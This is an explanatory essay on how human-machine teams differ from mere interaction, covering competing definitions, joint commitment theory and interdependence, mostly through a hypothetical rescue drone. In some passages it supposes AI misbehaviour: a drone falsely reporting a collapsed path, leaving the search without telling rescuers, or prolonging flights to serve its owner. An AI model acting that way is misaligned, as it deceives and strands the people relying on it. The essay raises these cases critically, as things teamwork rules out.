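# What separates a human-machine team from human-machine interaction

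## What is a team, and how did the word come to cover machines?

In human-machine teaming, one or more people work as a team with one or more machines. Researchers also call it human-autonomy teaming or human-AI teaming, depending on the machines they study. It is narrower than human-machine interaction, which covers every exchange between a person and a machine. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues point out in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) that an interaction need not have a goal. Someone who turns up a thermostat interacts with a machine, but hardly anyone would call the two a team. Many arrangements are harder to classify, and researchers disagree about where interaction ends and teamwork begins.

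Researchers have used the term "human-AI team" for a classroom, a clinical workflow, and one person taking advice from an AI system, according to *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of such studies. In one of the studies, an endoscopist reviews videos of lesions with AI support. In another, a simulated intensive-care team coordinates with an AI agent. Anyone who pools the two results under the heading "teams" is comparing an individual with a group.

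### Teams of people

The concept of a team comes from organisational psychology, the study of people at work. Mathieu et al. (2019), a review of research on team effectiveness, uses Steve Kozlowski and Daniel Ilgen's 2006 definition of a team as two or more people who interact socially, in person or online, and share at least one goal. They perform tasks that matter to an organisation, hold different roles, and depend on each other in workflow, goals and outcomes. They also work within a larger organisation that connects them to its other parts. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report focused mainly on military uses, uses a 1992 definition by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, in which members also adapt to one another as they work and belong to the team for a limited time.

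The lists differ slightly, even for human teams. *Work Groups and Teams in Organizations* (Kozlowski and Bell, 2013) lists seven features but leaves out distinct roles, although Kozlowski helped write both this list and the one from 2006. *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026) adds mutual accountability, which means that members answer to each other and succeed or fail together.

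Kozlowski and Bell use "team" and "group" interchangeably, though some scholars reserve "team" for a special kind of group. They consider workflow interdependence central to teams, meaning that the task itself ties one member's work to another's. When ten people fill envelopes at the same table, their output is the sum of what each person fills. A surgical team's output can't be divided this way, because what the surgeon can do at any moment depends on what the anaesthetist is doing. Kozlowski and Bell observe that many laboratory experiments on small groups resemble the envelope table, since the experimenters simply add up individual contributions and participants have little need to coordinate.

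The National Academies committee makes the same distinction with two military examples. People who each report to a superior officer and get separate orders are not a team, even though they presumably serve one mission. A soldier also doesn't form a team with a gun, a helmet or a map, however heavily the soldier relies on them, because the dependence runs one way and these objects have no understanding to share.

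### From dividing the work to the "team player"

For decades engineers asked which tasks should go to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what each does better. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out levels of automation, a scale running from a human who does everything to a computer that decides and acts alone. In both approaches, the designer's main task is to divide the work well.

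In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots and found crews who had lost track of what the flight automation was doing and what it would do next. The division of tasks was clear enough, but the crews had no good way to keep up with the machine. A 1991 NASA report by Malin and colleagues had already described an operator and an intelligent system as a joint team that actively cooperates, and in the early 2000s the idea became a research programme. Klaus Christoffersen and Woods wrote in 2002 about how to make automated systems "team players", and in 2004 Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges to doing so. The phrase "team players" described what designers wanted automation to become.

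Also in 2004, Katia Sycara and Michael Lewis described three roles a machine might play in a team. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), it can help an individual with their own task, act as an equal member, or support the team as a whole. Lyons and colleagues class ordinary decision aids as help for individuals and regard the other two roles as true human-autonomy teaming.

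Later researchers were less careful and began to use "team" as a label rather than an aim. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, mapped the literature from 2021 onwards by its citations and read the best-connected papers. Nearly all of these used "teaming", "collaboration" and "cooperation" as if they needed no explanation, and often interchangeably. They found only one elaborate definition. A search confined to about two years of work could well miss others, but one would expect a shared definition, if there was one, to appear in these papers because they were the most closely tied to the rest of the field.

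### The autopilot and the wingman

Most definitions rely on a contrast between automation and autonomy. Automation performs a defined task under conditions its designers fixed in advance, while an autonomous machine is able and permitted to choose its own actions in conditions nobody fully specified beforehand. The boundary is not clear-cut. For example, the National Academies committee counts space hardware that shuts itself down when it detects a fault as highly autonomous in that function, but by Lyons and colleagues' account, the shutdown looks like plain automation because the designers chose both the trigger and the response.

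Lyons and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a pilot flies with an advanced autopilot. It makes sophisticated decisions about stability, and the pilot's life depends on them, but the pilot treats it as one of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. In the second, the same pilot is asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, the pilot who flies alongside in support. Lyons and colleagues expect that the pilot would recoil. The drone raises questions that nobody asks about an autopilot: whether it will help when help is needed, whether it understands the threats as the pilot does, and whether the two can communicate well enough when things change.

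Lyons and colleagues believe that the two cases differ in kind, and that dealing with the wingman draws on habits of cooperation that humans evolved in foraging and war. They offer the cases as an illustration and report no experiment on them. Danger alone cannot be the difference, because the pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases. It is hard to tell what else the example shows, because the autopilot and the drone differ in several ways at once. The drone has more freedom to act, and the pilot can check less of what it does and has to coordinate with it about matters that no one settled before take-off. The drone is also unfamiliar, which might by itself account for some of the recoil.

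In other machines, these differences can occur separately. Paro, a robot in the form of a baby seal, draws social responses from people but has little autonomy, and no joint work depends on it. An automated warehouse cart may choose goals and steer around workers without any social relationship to them. Robots in a manufacturing cell exchange parts with a person all day, so interdependence is high, yet Lyons and colleagues see no need for the worker to think of them as human-like. They rate the wingman high on autonomy, interdependence and perceived human-likeness, and hypothesize that human habits of cooperation improve performance where autonomy and interdependence are both high.

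### Five definitions side by side

Lyons and colleagues conclude that a human-autonomy team needs five elements. The machine has a high level of agency, meaning the capability and authority to act when and how it chooses. It communicates, and what it communicates lets the human understand its intent. Human and machine share mental models, that is, compatible pictures of the task, the division of labour and each other's strengths. And they are interdependent. (Berretta and colleagues credit this list to O'Neill and colleagues, but it belongs to Lyons and colleagues.)

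A 2022 review by O'Neill and colleagues defines a human-autonomy team as people and autonomous agents who depend on each other in activity and outcomes and pursue a common goal as a collective. Each of them must be "recognized as a unique team member occupying a distinct role on the team", and the agent must have a minimum level of agency, which the review specifies. Researchers commonly cite this definition, according to Hughes and Habli (2026) in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, and O'Neill repeats it word for word in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*.

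The National Academies committee defines a human-AI team as people and AI systems "requiring collaboration and coordination to achieve successful task completion", a phrase from a 2007 paper on human-automation teams. The committee narrows this broad definition by requiring that the AI be capable of interdependence and have some autonomy in carrying out its part. In the committee's glossary, a teammate may be an animal, a robot or a piece of software, but the entry for "team", in Salas's words, refers to "two or more people". Under a literal reading, a lone pilot and a drone could therefore be teammates without being a team.

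Berretta and colleagues searched for an adequate definition, found none, and wrote their own. They define teaming as a process in which people and at least partially autonomous AI systems pursue a common goal and depend on each other to reach it. Both sides are "acting as team members", each brings "unique and complementary capabilities", and their roles shift as the work proceeds. This is by far the most demanding of the five definitions, because it requires coordination, mutual communication, shared intents, shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models and trust.

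Verhagen and colleagues return to a simpler definition. At least one human and one machine work toward a shared goal, and their interaction becomes teamwork when their activities and outcomes are interdependent and the machine acts independently and proactively. One of their examples, firefighters operating a robot by remote control, fits this definition badly. The firefighters depend on the robot, but it does not act on its own initiative while they are steering it.

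| Definition | Shared goal | Interdependence | Machine autonomy | Communication | Distinct role | Recognition as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues (2021) | Assumed, not listed | Yes | Yes, a high level | Yes, including intent | Not listed | Not listed |
| O’Neill and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes, in activities and outcomes | Yes, a degree | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| National Academies (2022) | Yes, from its definition of "team" | Yes | Yes, a degree | Not listed | Yes, from its definition of "team" | No |
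| Berretta and colleagues (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least partial | Yes, mutual | Yes, but changing | No; the machine must act as a member |
| Verhagen and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Yes, in activities and outcomes | Yes, with proactivity | Not listed | Usual, not required | No |

Interdependence and machine autonomy are the only requirements stated outright in all five. Autonomy is absent from the psychologists' lists of what makes a team, presumably because nobody doubted that people have it. The surrounding organisation no longer appears in any row. Lyons and colleagues do discuss it, and conclude that a machine on a team needs no ability to weigh goals in general, because it takes its larger objectives from the parent organisation, as a human member would.

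The National Academies committee says teammates need not be equal in capability, responsibility or authority, and reports general agreement that the human should be in charge. It gives the example of the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, where dogs and drones worked with human rescuers. The dogs and drones counted as part of the response without having to search the way a person would.

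The definitions differ most on whether people must recognise the AI as a team member. O'Neill and colleagues, quoted by Berretta and colleagues, hold that there is no team if they do not. Under this definition, the pilot who recoils from the drone is not on a team with it, but a colleague who gladly accepts it and flies the same mission in the same way is. Under the other four definitions, either both pilots are on a team with the drone or neither is.

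The requirement still has a sound basis, because human teams have boundaries. Dell'Anna and colleagues began from an established questionnaire in which one mark of a real team is that every member knows who is on it and who is not, and the 50 researchers they consulted thought such boundaries important for teams of people and AI as well. But knowing who is on the team is different from accepting the machine as a fellow member. The reluctant pilot knows that the drone is part of the flight but does not accept it as a teammate. "Recognized" in O'Neill's definition could mean either. O'Neill also concedes that the 76 studies in the review did not always make clear whether participants saw the machine as a member. The reviewers included some studies on the presumption that they had, because other research suggested this was likely.

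Berretta and colleagues' definition leaves out recognition of the machine as a team member, although they describe it as an extension of O'Neill's that keeps every aspect of the original. Their phrase "acting as team members" describes how the machine behaves, and a machine could behave that way for months while the person working with it regards it as equipment.

Hughes and Habli doubt that definitions this abstract can distinguish teams from other arrangements of people and machines. Researchers have used the same term for a person and an AI system that use facial recognition to decide who may enter a restricted building, and for two people and an AI flying a reconnaissance mission to take photographs. Hughes and Habli ask how "unique and complementary capabilities" would separate a teammate from a tool, since a good tool also does what its user cannot. Nearly every definition also includes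 a common goal, and they ask what it means to share one with an AI, and whether it is the goal of the immediate task or of the team as a whole.

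## Can a machine share a goal with a person?

People use the phrase "common goal" for three different arrangements. Two parties may want the same outcome. They may earn the same score, so that anything good for one is equally good for the other. Or they may be jointly committed to an outcome, meaning they have taken it on together and neither may quietly drop it. The first two require little of a machine, but joint commitment requires much more, and most of the disagreement is about joint commitment.

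Even people who want the same outcome are not necessarily a team. In *Shared Cooperative Activity*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1999) points out that two people might paint the same house without knowing about each other, or might know and not care. Lyons and colleagues add that members of a human team must intend to support the goal they share, since someone can want a project to succeed and still leave the work to everyone else.

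In game theory, a common-payoff game is one in which every combination of choices gives all the players the same payoff. Suppose a rescuer and a drone are looking for a hiker who is in either the north valley or the south valley, and each must choose a valley without hearing from the other. If they cover both valleys, each scores 1. If they go to the same one, each scores 0. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so neither has any reason to cheat. They can still fail, because sending the rescuer north and the drone south scores the same as the reverse, which leaves them no basis for choosing between the two plans. If each tosses a coin, they will end up in the same valley half the time.

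The score may also be the wrong one. A designer might reward the drone for the area it covers, when the rescuer wants the hiker found. The same search usually serves both goals. But if the hiker is most likely in a small ravine that takes an hour to search, the drone would score higher by covering more ground elsewhere, so it and the rescuer were never playing a common-payoff game.

### Intending that we do it

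*A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the features that Bratman finds in two people singing a duet but not in the oblivious house painters. The partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it.

In *Massively Shared Agency*, the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011) illustrates Bratman's conditions with a couple cooking dinner. Each must intend that they cook dinner, not just that he or she does a share of it. If he intends only to make a side dish and she intends only to bake a cake, neither is under any pressure to cook the main course. Each must also intend that dinner come about through the other's intention. Otherwise he could carry out his own intention by seizing her hands and chopping the vegetables with them. Their detailed plans must mesh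 too. If she means to deglaze the pan with water and he secretly fills her measuring cup with wine, she helps cook dinner, but not in the way she planned. All of this must also be common knowledge between them.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that each partner's intention lasts, other things being equal, only as long as the other's does. If two people plan a trip to Boston, their intentions might depend on each other in this way because travelling alone is no fun, because each needs the other's help to board the plane, or because they promised, and they can still have quite different reasons for going.

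These conditions are about minds, and it is far from obvious that a drone has intentions. But Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient for acting together, not as necessary, and he allows that other mechanisms could serve the same function, so a machine may still be able to act together with a person. A drone could plan its route around the rescuer's, replan when the rescuer changes course, and light up a gully that the rescuer has to cross. If its plan called for the rescuer to take the south valley, the rescuer would have to choose that route freely. The drone could not, for example, send a false report that the north path had collapsed.

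Philosophers disagree about whether the partners must also owe each other something. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, which draws here on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, people who agree to do something together may rebuke each other for not playing their parts properly. Bratman thinks that such obligations are common but separable from the shared intention. He imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play together, because each intends that they do so and adjusts to the others. A machine has a much better chance of sharing a goal on Bratman's view, because few people believe that a machine such as a printer can break a promise to them.

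### A convoy and a search party

In *On Acting Together* (1990), Levesque, Cohen and Nunes formalized joint commitment in logic. They had machines in mind from the start, and in a footnote they asked readers to read "his" as "its" where the agent is a robot.

Their main example is a convoy. In ordinary traffic, cars move at the same time and the rules of the road coordinate them, but nobody would call this teamwork. Now suppose that driver A agrees to lead driver B home. A intends to lead until B knows the way, B intends to follow, and each knows the other's intention. This looks like a shared goal, but it can easily fail. A may realise that they don't know where B lives. A must then give up the intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Or B may recognise a street, decide that the job is done, and pull over without A knowing why.

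This can happen even if both drivers are considerate. If A makes a turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead, and so make other plans. If B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way and drive on. B might even be afraid to stop for that reason. Rewarding both drivers by the same score wouldn't help, since neither gains from the other getting lost. The convoy fails because each driver has to allow for the fact that the other may have privately given up.

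Levesque and colleagues build a commitment that can survive this, starting with one person. An agent has a persistent goal if they believe that something is not yet true, want it to become true, and go on wanting it until they believe either that it is true or that it never will be. Extending this definition to two agents takes more than replacing belief with mutual belief, because the two agents' beliefs can differ. If one member of a pair discovers that the goal is impossible, the pair does not yet mutually believe it, whereas an agent acting alone would know enough to drop the goal.

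Their solution is what they call a weak goal. A partner has a weak goal if one of these is true:

- They don't believe that the pair has reached the goal, and they want to reach it.
- They believe that the pair has reached the goal, and they want both partners to know it.
- They believe that the goal is impossible, and they want both partners to know it.

The full definition of a joint persistent goal can then be written in one line, where *p* is the goal and *q* is the reason for having it:

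JPG(*p*, *q*) = MB(not *p*) and MG(*p*) and [WMG(*p*) until MB(*p*) or MB(never *p*) or MB(not *q*)]

MB is mutual belief. MG means that both partners want *p* and mutually believe that they do. WMG means that they mutually believe each has at least a weak goal. In words, the partners agree that they have not reached the goal yet and that both want to. From then on, each can count on the other either to be pursuing the goal or to be trying to tell them why not. This lasts until they agree that they have succeeded, that they cannot succeed, or that they no longer have a reason to try.

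A partner who privately learns that the goal is achieved or impossible is therefore no longer committed to pursuing it, but becomes committed to telling the other partner. B cannot turn off for home on recognising the street without signalling first. The other partner may waste some effort before the news arrives, but knows that B is committed to passing it on. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argues that, in return for this overhead, the partners can share the work in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

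Under the 1990 definition, a partner who privately finds that the reason for the goal no longer holds must keep pursuing it until both agree, but oddly has no stated duty to raise the matter. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone give a version of the theory in which a partner who believes the goal is irrelevant must also aim to let the team know.

The same test applies to the rescue drone. It has searched the north valley for three hours, and its software estimates a 2 per cent chance of finding the hiker there. If it then flies back to its charging station, it has still pursued the same outcome as the rescuers and earned the same score, and going back may even be the best use of its battery. But the rescuers see only a drone flying away, and they may think it has found the hiker or has a fault. The drone has done what B did by pulling over to enjoy the scenery, so it fails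 the test.

Suppose instead that the drone sends a message before leaving. The commitment lasts until both sides know, so the drone has to check that the message arrived and resend it if it did not. Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that partners can always reach mutual belief in the end, which is optimistic in the mountains. A radio link that might lose any message can never produce full mutual belief, however many acknowledgements the two sides exchange, because whoever sends the last one cannot know that it arrived. In practice the rescuers would settle for an acknowledgement or two. They could also agree beforehand that the commitment to search ends at dusk, since the theory allows commitments to expire.

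The theory treats a goal as hopeless only if the agent believes it is impossible, and a 2 per cent chance is not impossible. The drone has found that the search is a poor use of its time, which is closer to the pointless case. The rescuers would probably want to decide for themselves how small a chance justifies another hour, so they need to hear from the drone before it stops searching. Under the 1990 definition, it would have to carry on until they agreed.

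The people have to pass the test as well. If the rescuers find the hiker in the south valley and go home without recalling the drone, they have treated it as equipment. Levesque and colleagues hold that there is no joint commitment if one party doubts the other's goals, even if the other party thinks there is one. By this standard, the pilot who recoils from a drone wingman has no joint commitment with it, however well it flies. This demanding standard would also rule out many human partnerships.

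Software can follow much of this. Tambe (1997), for instance, starts from the contrast between traffic and a convoy and develops a general model of teamwork for software agents. The generality is important because an agent with a general rule to report whatever has put the goal out of reach can report problems that nobody listed in advance, whereas a low-battery light reports only the one problem its designer thought of.

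### The basic compact

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) borrow the convoy example, name the drivers Alice and Bob, and draw a looser idea from it. They argue that joint activity rests on a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support the coordination the work needs. Those who enter it relax some of their own short-term goals. While Bob is following her, Alice drives more slowly, doesn't weave through traffic, and passes up a shorter but more complicated route. The parties also agree to repair misunderstandings and to give notice before they drop out. They have to keep renewing the compact as they go, and it can be weak. Some teams deliberately make simpler plans because they know they cannot manage complicated ones together.

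The compact does not require a common goal. Members of a relay team share a goal, but drivers who each want a safe journey can also have a compact, and so can two people in a furious argument, as long as both want to keep arguing. Klein and colleagues therefore find a kind of coordination in highway traffic, although they don't consider the drivers a formal team. Levesque and colleagues use traffic to show what teamwork is not. A team may well need a basic compact, but the compact can't distinguish a team from strangers who are careful around each other.

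It is also a little unclear what a machine would give up. Alice gives up getting home sooner. A drone built only for the search loses nothing by flying slowly enough for the rescuer to keep up, unless its designers have given it another aim to sacrifice, such as saving battery or covering more ground. If they have, one can at least check whether it makes that sacrifice.

Cockpit automation has broken the compact in a much simpler way. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which pilots had programmed altitude limits for an approach to one runway when air traffic control switched them to another. The automation accepted the new runway but deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the displays. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did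 notice could not recover before the plane broke the limits. The software had dropped part of the goal, which a human co-pilot would have known still mattered.

Klein and colleagues argue that a machine team player must understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal when it can't or won't take part fully, and read such signals from others. In 2004 they thought no existing or foreseeable automation could do all this as people do. At best, a future machine might belong to a team as a young child can, taking things literally and missing nuance. They noted that online route planners could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows. That example has dated, since a present-day language model can ask the traveller. But a model that understands very well what a traveller wants could still fail to signal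 that it has stopped work.

### Who chose the goal?

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson would object to saying that a drone collaborates with rescuers, even if it did everything a considerate convoy driver does. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. They describe a machine's relationship to people as heteronomy, because at least one human always chooses its ends, although the machine may have considerable freedom in choosing the means. That human's interests may differ from those of the person working with the machine. In most workplaces, the human choosing the ends will be the employer, who is likely to own the AI "co-worker".

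In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a set of lecture slides, Bryson (2026) says that robots are not peers and that trust is a relationship between peers. Bryson also denies that an AI "friend" is autonomous. It consists of a model derived from human culture, guardrails that its makers designed and trained, and some memory of the user, and the same arrangement serves billions of users.

One objection is that the person who set the machine's goal may be working against the person who uses it. This is a real problem, and it can be hard to see. A rescue service that owns its drone presumably wants what its rescuers want. A contractor that charges by the flight hour, however, might prefer a longer search, and its drone could stay in the air for the contractor's benefit while the rescuers believed that it shared their goal. Calling this "collaboration" would be misleading. But the problem depends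 on who owns the drone and what they built it to do, and a different owner could avoid it, so it doesn't show that machines in general cannot share a goal with the people who use them.

The other objection is that a machine cannot share a goal it had no say in. This applies to every machine, but also to human subordinates, such as a new nurse who did not choose the hospital's aims or a conscript who did not choose the war. If members had to help choose the goal, a large share of the teams that psychologists study would not be teams.

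### Captains, crews and hired painters

Bratman accepted that an orchestra following its conductor could be engaged in shared cooperative activity, but for simplicity he set aside institutions with authority. Shapiro examines these asymmetric cases, in which the partners differ in power or in how much they care.

In one of Shapiro's examples, some friends plan to sail from New York to Nova Scotia. They coordinated badly in storms on an earlier trip, so this time they appoint one of them captain. The captain can order the crew to change their plans, but not the reverse. Their plans still have to mesh, and orders are just a quicker way to achieve that than bargaining. Shapiro concludes that the friends are still sailing together.

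Evans and colleagues could accept this example fairly easily, because the crew chose both the voyage and the captain. The other example is harder for them. Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do what he tells them. Baker scrapes the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie applies the new paint. Neither cares about the house, and they may even hate Abel. When Charlie announces halfway through that he is quitting, Baker replies that he doesn't care, because he will get his money anyway. Shapiro argues that if Charlie changes his mind and stays, the two will still have intentionally painted the house together. They share a plan, which Abel designed so that their parts would add up to a painted house. Each accepts the plan, which means doing his own part and letting the other do his, and they settle any conflict by listening to Abel.

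A robot could take Baker's place on roughly these terms. This helps the case for machines less than it seems to, because Baker and Charlie fail the convoy test badly. Baker wouldn't even tell Abel that Charlie had left. If they are working together, then people can work together with nothing like a joint commitment, and many readers will hesitate to call these two a team. An account with requirements this weak would count the machine as a partner, but it would also count a great deal else.

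Baker still differs from the robot in that he took on Abel's goal for a reason of his own and could have turned it down. Nobody made the robot an offer, and it had nothing to weigh against one. This difference may be the basis of the worry about designed machines. Plenty of people get their goals from someone else, but their other goals give them grounds to accept or refuse. Klein and colleagues report that William Clancey made a similar point in 2004. He held that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that allows someone to have a personal project, beyond a job or a task, and he preferred to call software agents assistants. Klein and colleagues were sympathetic, but kept the word "teamwork" because they thought it might help designers build automation that surprises people less.

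Whether a partner could have refused matters a great deal to how one should treat the partner, but it is less clear that it affects whether the two share a goal. Bratman considers a shared intention that one partner has coerced the other into. He treats it as a hard case for the view that partners always have obligations to each other, and does not suggest that the coercion stops them from sharing an intention. A sailor whom the navy has forced aboard can still haul a rope in time with the others and warn them when it is about to snap.

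Having a say also comes in degrees. Bryson describes the autonomy of nations as a continuum, since no nation fully controls what happens inside its borders, and something similar seems true of people at work. Klein and colleagues want a machine team player to be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes. A drone that reports a 2 per cent chance in the north valley, proposes moving to the south one, and waits for an answer is negotiating in a small way. The rescuers may overrule it, but they might also overrule a new recruit, who didn't choose the search either.

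## What kind of interdependence separates a team from a sequence of steps?

A drone and a rescue party can share a goal and barely affect each other's work. Suppose the drone photographs the north valley while the rescuers walk the south one, and in the evening the rescuers add up the ground both have covered. Both contributed to the search, but neither had to wait for the other or change course because of what the other did. In 1967 the organisational theorist James Thompson called this pooled interdependence and distinguished it from sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Later researchers added a fourth type, intensive interdependence.

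In sequential work, one party's output is the other's input. The drone photographs both valleys, then lands, and an analyst goes through the pictures. In reciprocal work, outputs go back and forth. The drone finds a warm patch under some trees, the operator looks at the image and asks for a lower pass, and then uses the new image to decide where to send the drone next. In intensive work, everyone acts on the same task at the same time. A rescuer and a walking robot might carry a stretcher down a slope of boulders, and each has to respond at once if the other slips.

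*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a technical report, gives a call centre as an example of pooled work and an assembly line as an example of sequential work. It describes reciprocal work as a two-way flow between "adjacent" workers. One person and one machine working as a pair are always adjacent, so for them reciprocal and intensive work differ only in whether they take turns or act together.

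Where a team begins on this scale is less obvious. The same technical report describes a questionnaire on which people rate tasks from "not a team task" through the four types. Pooled work is one step above "not a team task", so call-centre workers who never speak to each other would be doing a weak kind of team task. Kozlowski and Bell would hardly agree, since they used people filling envelopes at one table to show what teamwork is not. Taxonomies of team characteristics divide interdependence into the four types, as Hughes and Habli observe, but definitions of human-machine teaming do not. A definition that requires only interdependence could therefore count a drone and a rescue party in separate valleys as a team.

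Sequential work is harder to judge. The analyst depends on the drone for pictures, but the drone doesn't depend on the analyst. A relay team also works in sequence, yet people readily call it a team. The difference is in the handover, when both runners are moving for a few metres and must match each other's speed or drop the baton. An analyst who opens a folder of pictures doesn't have to coordinate with the drone in this way. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) makes a similar contrast between two people lifting a couch, who need a signal to start, and two people sharing a hammer, who may only need to notice when it is free.

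"Team" seems apt once work flows both ways and each party has to respond to what the other has just done. A single job can shift into and out of teamwork several times. The scheme for classifying AI benchmark work in *Harder Than the Task* (2026) records only the most demanding type of interdependence present. If an operator and a drone searched separately all day, apart from ten minutes spent on the operator's request for a lower pass, the scheme would classify the whole day as reciprocal. It would be more accurate to say that they worked as a team for ten minutes.

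### The duet and the guide dog

Thompson classified interdependence by the outputs that pass between parties. But a rescuer who calls "watch your step" to a colleague crossing a slope passes on no output, and the colleague might well have crossed safely without the warning. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) find Thompson's types relevant to people and machines but too coarse for close collaboration. In their approach, called coactive design, engineers start with how people and robots will depend on each other, rather than considering only how much the robot can do alone.

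On the simplest account, two parties are interdependent when each lacks something the other has. Johnson and colleagues call this kind of lack dependence. A party is dependent if it lacks some knowledge, skill, ability or resource it needs to do an activity competently by itself in the current circumstances. For example, a robot that fetches drinks may be able to find and open the fridge but have too little battery left for the trip.

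Dependence explains why many partnerships begin, but it leaves out much of what happens in them. A blind person gets a guide dog because they cannot see the way, but the partnership creates a new dependency, since the person now has to control where the dog goes. A list of the person's missing abilities drawn up beforehand would not have included this need, because it exists only during the partnership.

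Two people can also be interdependent when neither lacks anything the task requires. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, borrow an example from the linguist Herbert Clark, who compared playing a piece of music as a solo and as a duet. The notes may be the same and both musicians may know them perfectly, but in the duet they also have to keep time with each other and recover together from mistakes, which a skilled soloist may not be able to do well.

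Johnson and colleagues therefore define interdependence as the set of relationships that the parties to a joint activity use to manage what they depend on each other for. These relationships have to be complementary, since one party can give help only if the other is able to take it. Some are required, or "hard", as when a robot that can lift at most 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", meaning that the work could go on without them but goes better with them. For example, a colleague might mention that they are running late, or that it has started to rain.

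Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle these optional relationships, though they offer this as an observation, without measurements. The observation helps explain why a chart of steps is a poor picture of teamwork. A chart of the search would have an arrow from the drone's pictures to the analyst, because the analyst cannot start without them. It would probably have no arrow for a warning from the drone that fog is coming in, because the search can continue without one.

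A chart can also make simultaneous work look like a series of turns. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, examine a version of one level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, at which the computer selects an action and informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The description has the computer act first and the human second, and it includes no stop command. But the human can stop the action in time only by monitoring and judging it while the computer works.

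### What partners need from each other

Johnson and colleagues give an example from Terrence Fong's work, in which a robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could tell more reliably. For the help to work, the person had to see the obstacle, the person's answer had to change what the robot did next, and the person had to be able to count on the robot to ask before it drove on. Fong's solution was a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. The help was opportunistic, because the robot decided for itself if nobody answered in time.

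Johnson and colleagues generalise these needs as observability, predictability and directability, and each applies to both partners.

Observability means that a partner makes the relevant parts of its condition and knowledge available to others, and can notice and interpret their signals. Predictability means that others can rely on what a partner will do when they plan their own actions, and that the partner also takes their likely actions into account. Directability means that a partner can influence what others do and take direction from them. This influence can be an order, a suggestion, or a warning that the person or machine giving it expects will change another's behaviour.

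The drone that flew back to its charging station without a message may have been directable, but the rescuers couldn't see why it was leaving and couldn't have predicted that it would. Johnson and colleagues find similar difficulties in a field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen, in which a science team worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, which made problems hard to interpret, and they struggled to understand why it made certain decisions.

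Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as bad as too little, and recommend only enough to support the relationships the designer has chosen. For example, an operator who has to read a drone's battery voltage every second may miss the picture of the hiker.

### An operator, a drone and a table

Johnson and colleagues use an interdependence analysis table to find out which relationships are possible. The designer divides the job into subtasks and lists the capacities each one needs. The next columns show one way of sharing the work, with one party performing and the others supporting. Further columns show alternatives with the roles changed. The designer then assigns each party a colour, which has a different meaning for performers than for supporters.

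| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Can supply something that the performer needs |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is rated yellow as a performer, and a person who could check its guesses is rated yellow as a supporter. A robot that cannot open a door is rated red as a performer for that task. Orange in the supporter's column marks a required relationship, while yellow and green mark opportunistic ones. If the supporter is red, the performer has to work alone.

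Suppose a rescue service fills in the table for a drone that can fly itself and an operator with a video link. The ratings are invented, and a better camera or a more experienced operator would change them.

| Subtask | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Green: can fly the whole pattern | Green: knows where lost hikers tend to go | Orange: can steer, but needs something to fly | Orange: supplies flight and a camera |
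| Recognise a survivor | Yellow: may confuse a person with a deer or a rock | Yellow: can check doubtful images | Yellow: may tire and miss small shapes | Yellow: can mark warm spots and fly lower |
| Decide whether to send a crew | Yellow: can estimate the odds and dangers, sometimes badly | Yellow: can correct the estimates | Yellow: may not know the state of the route | Yellow: can inspect the route |

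A simple division of labour would give each subtask to the human or the machine, whichever seems better at it. The drone would search and send pictures, and the operator would look at them and make the decision. This is a sequence of steps in which the drone's part ends once it has sent the pictures, so it could then search elsewhere.

But this plan leaves out the relationship in the last cell of the table. Suppose the operator is fairly sure that a shape in one picture is the hiker. The only way up is through a gully that was dry in the morning, but it has rained since. The operator can decide without help, so the division of labour doesn't prompt anyone to involve the drone. Yet the drone could check the gully in two minutes, which might keep a crew from walking into a flood.

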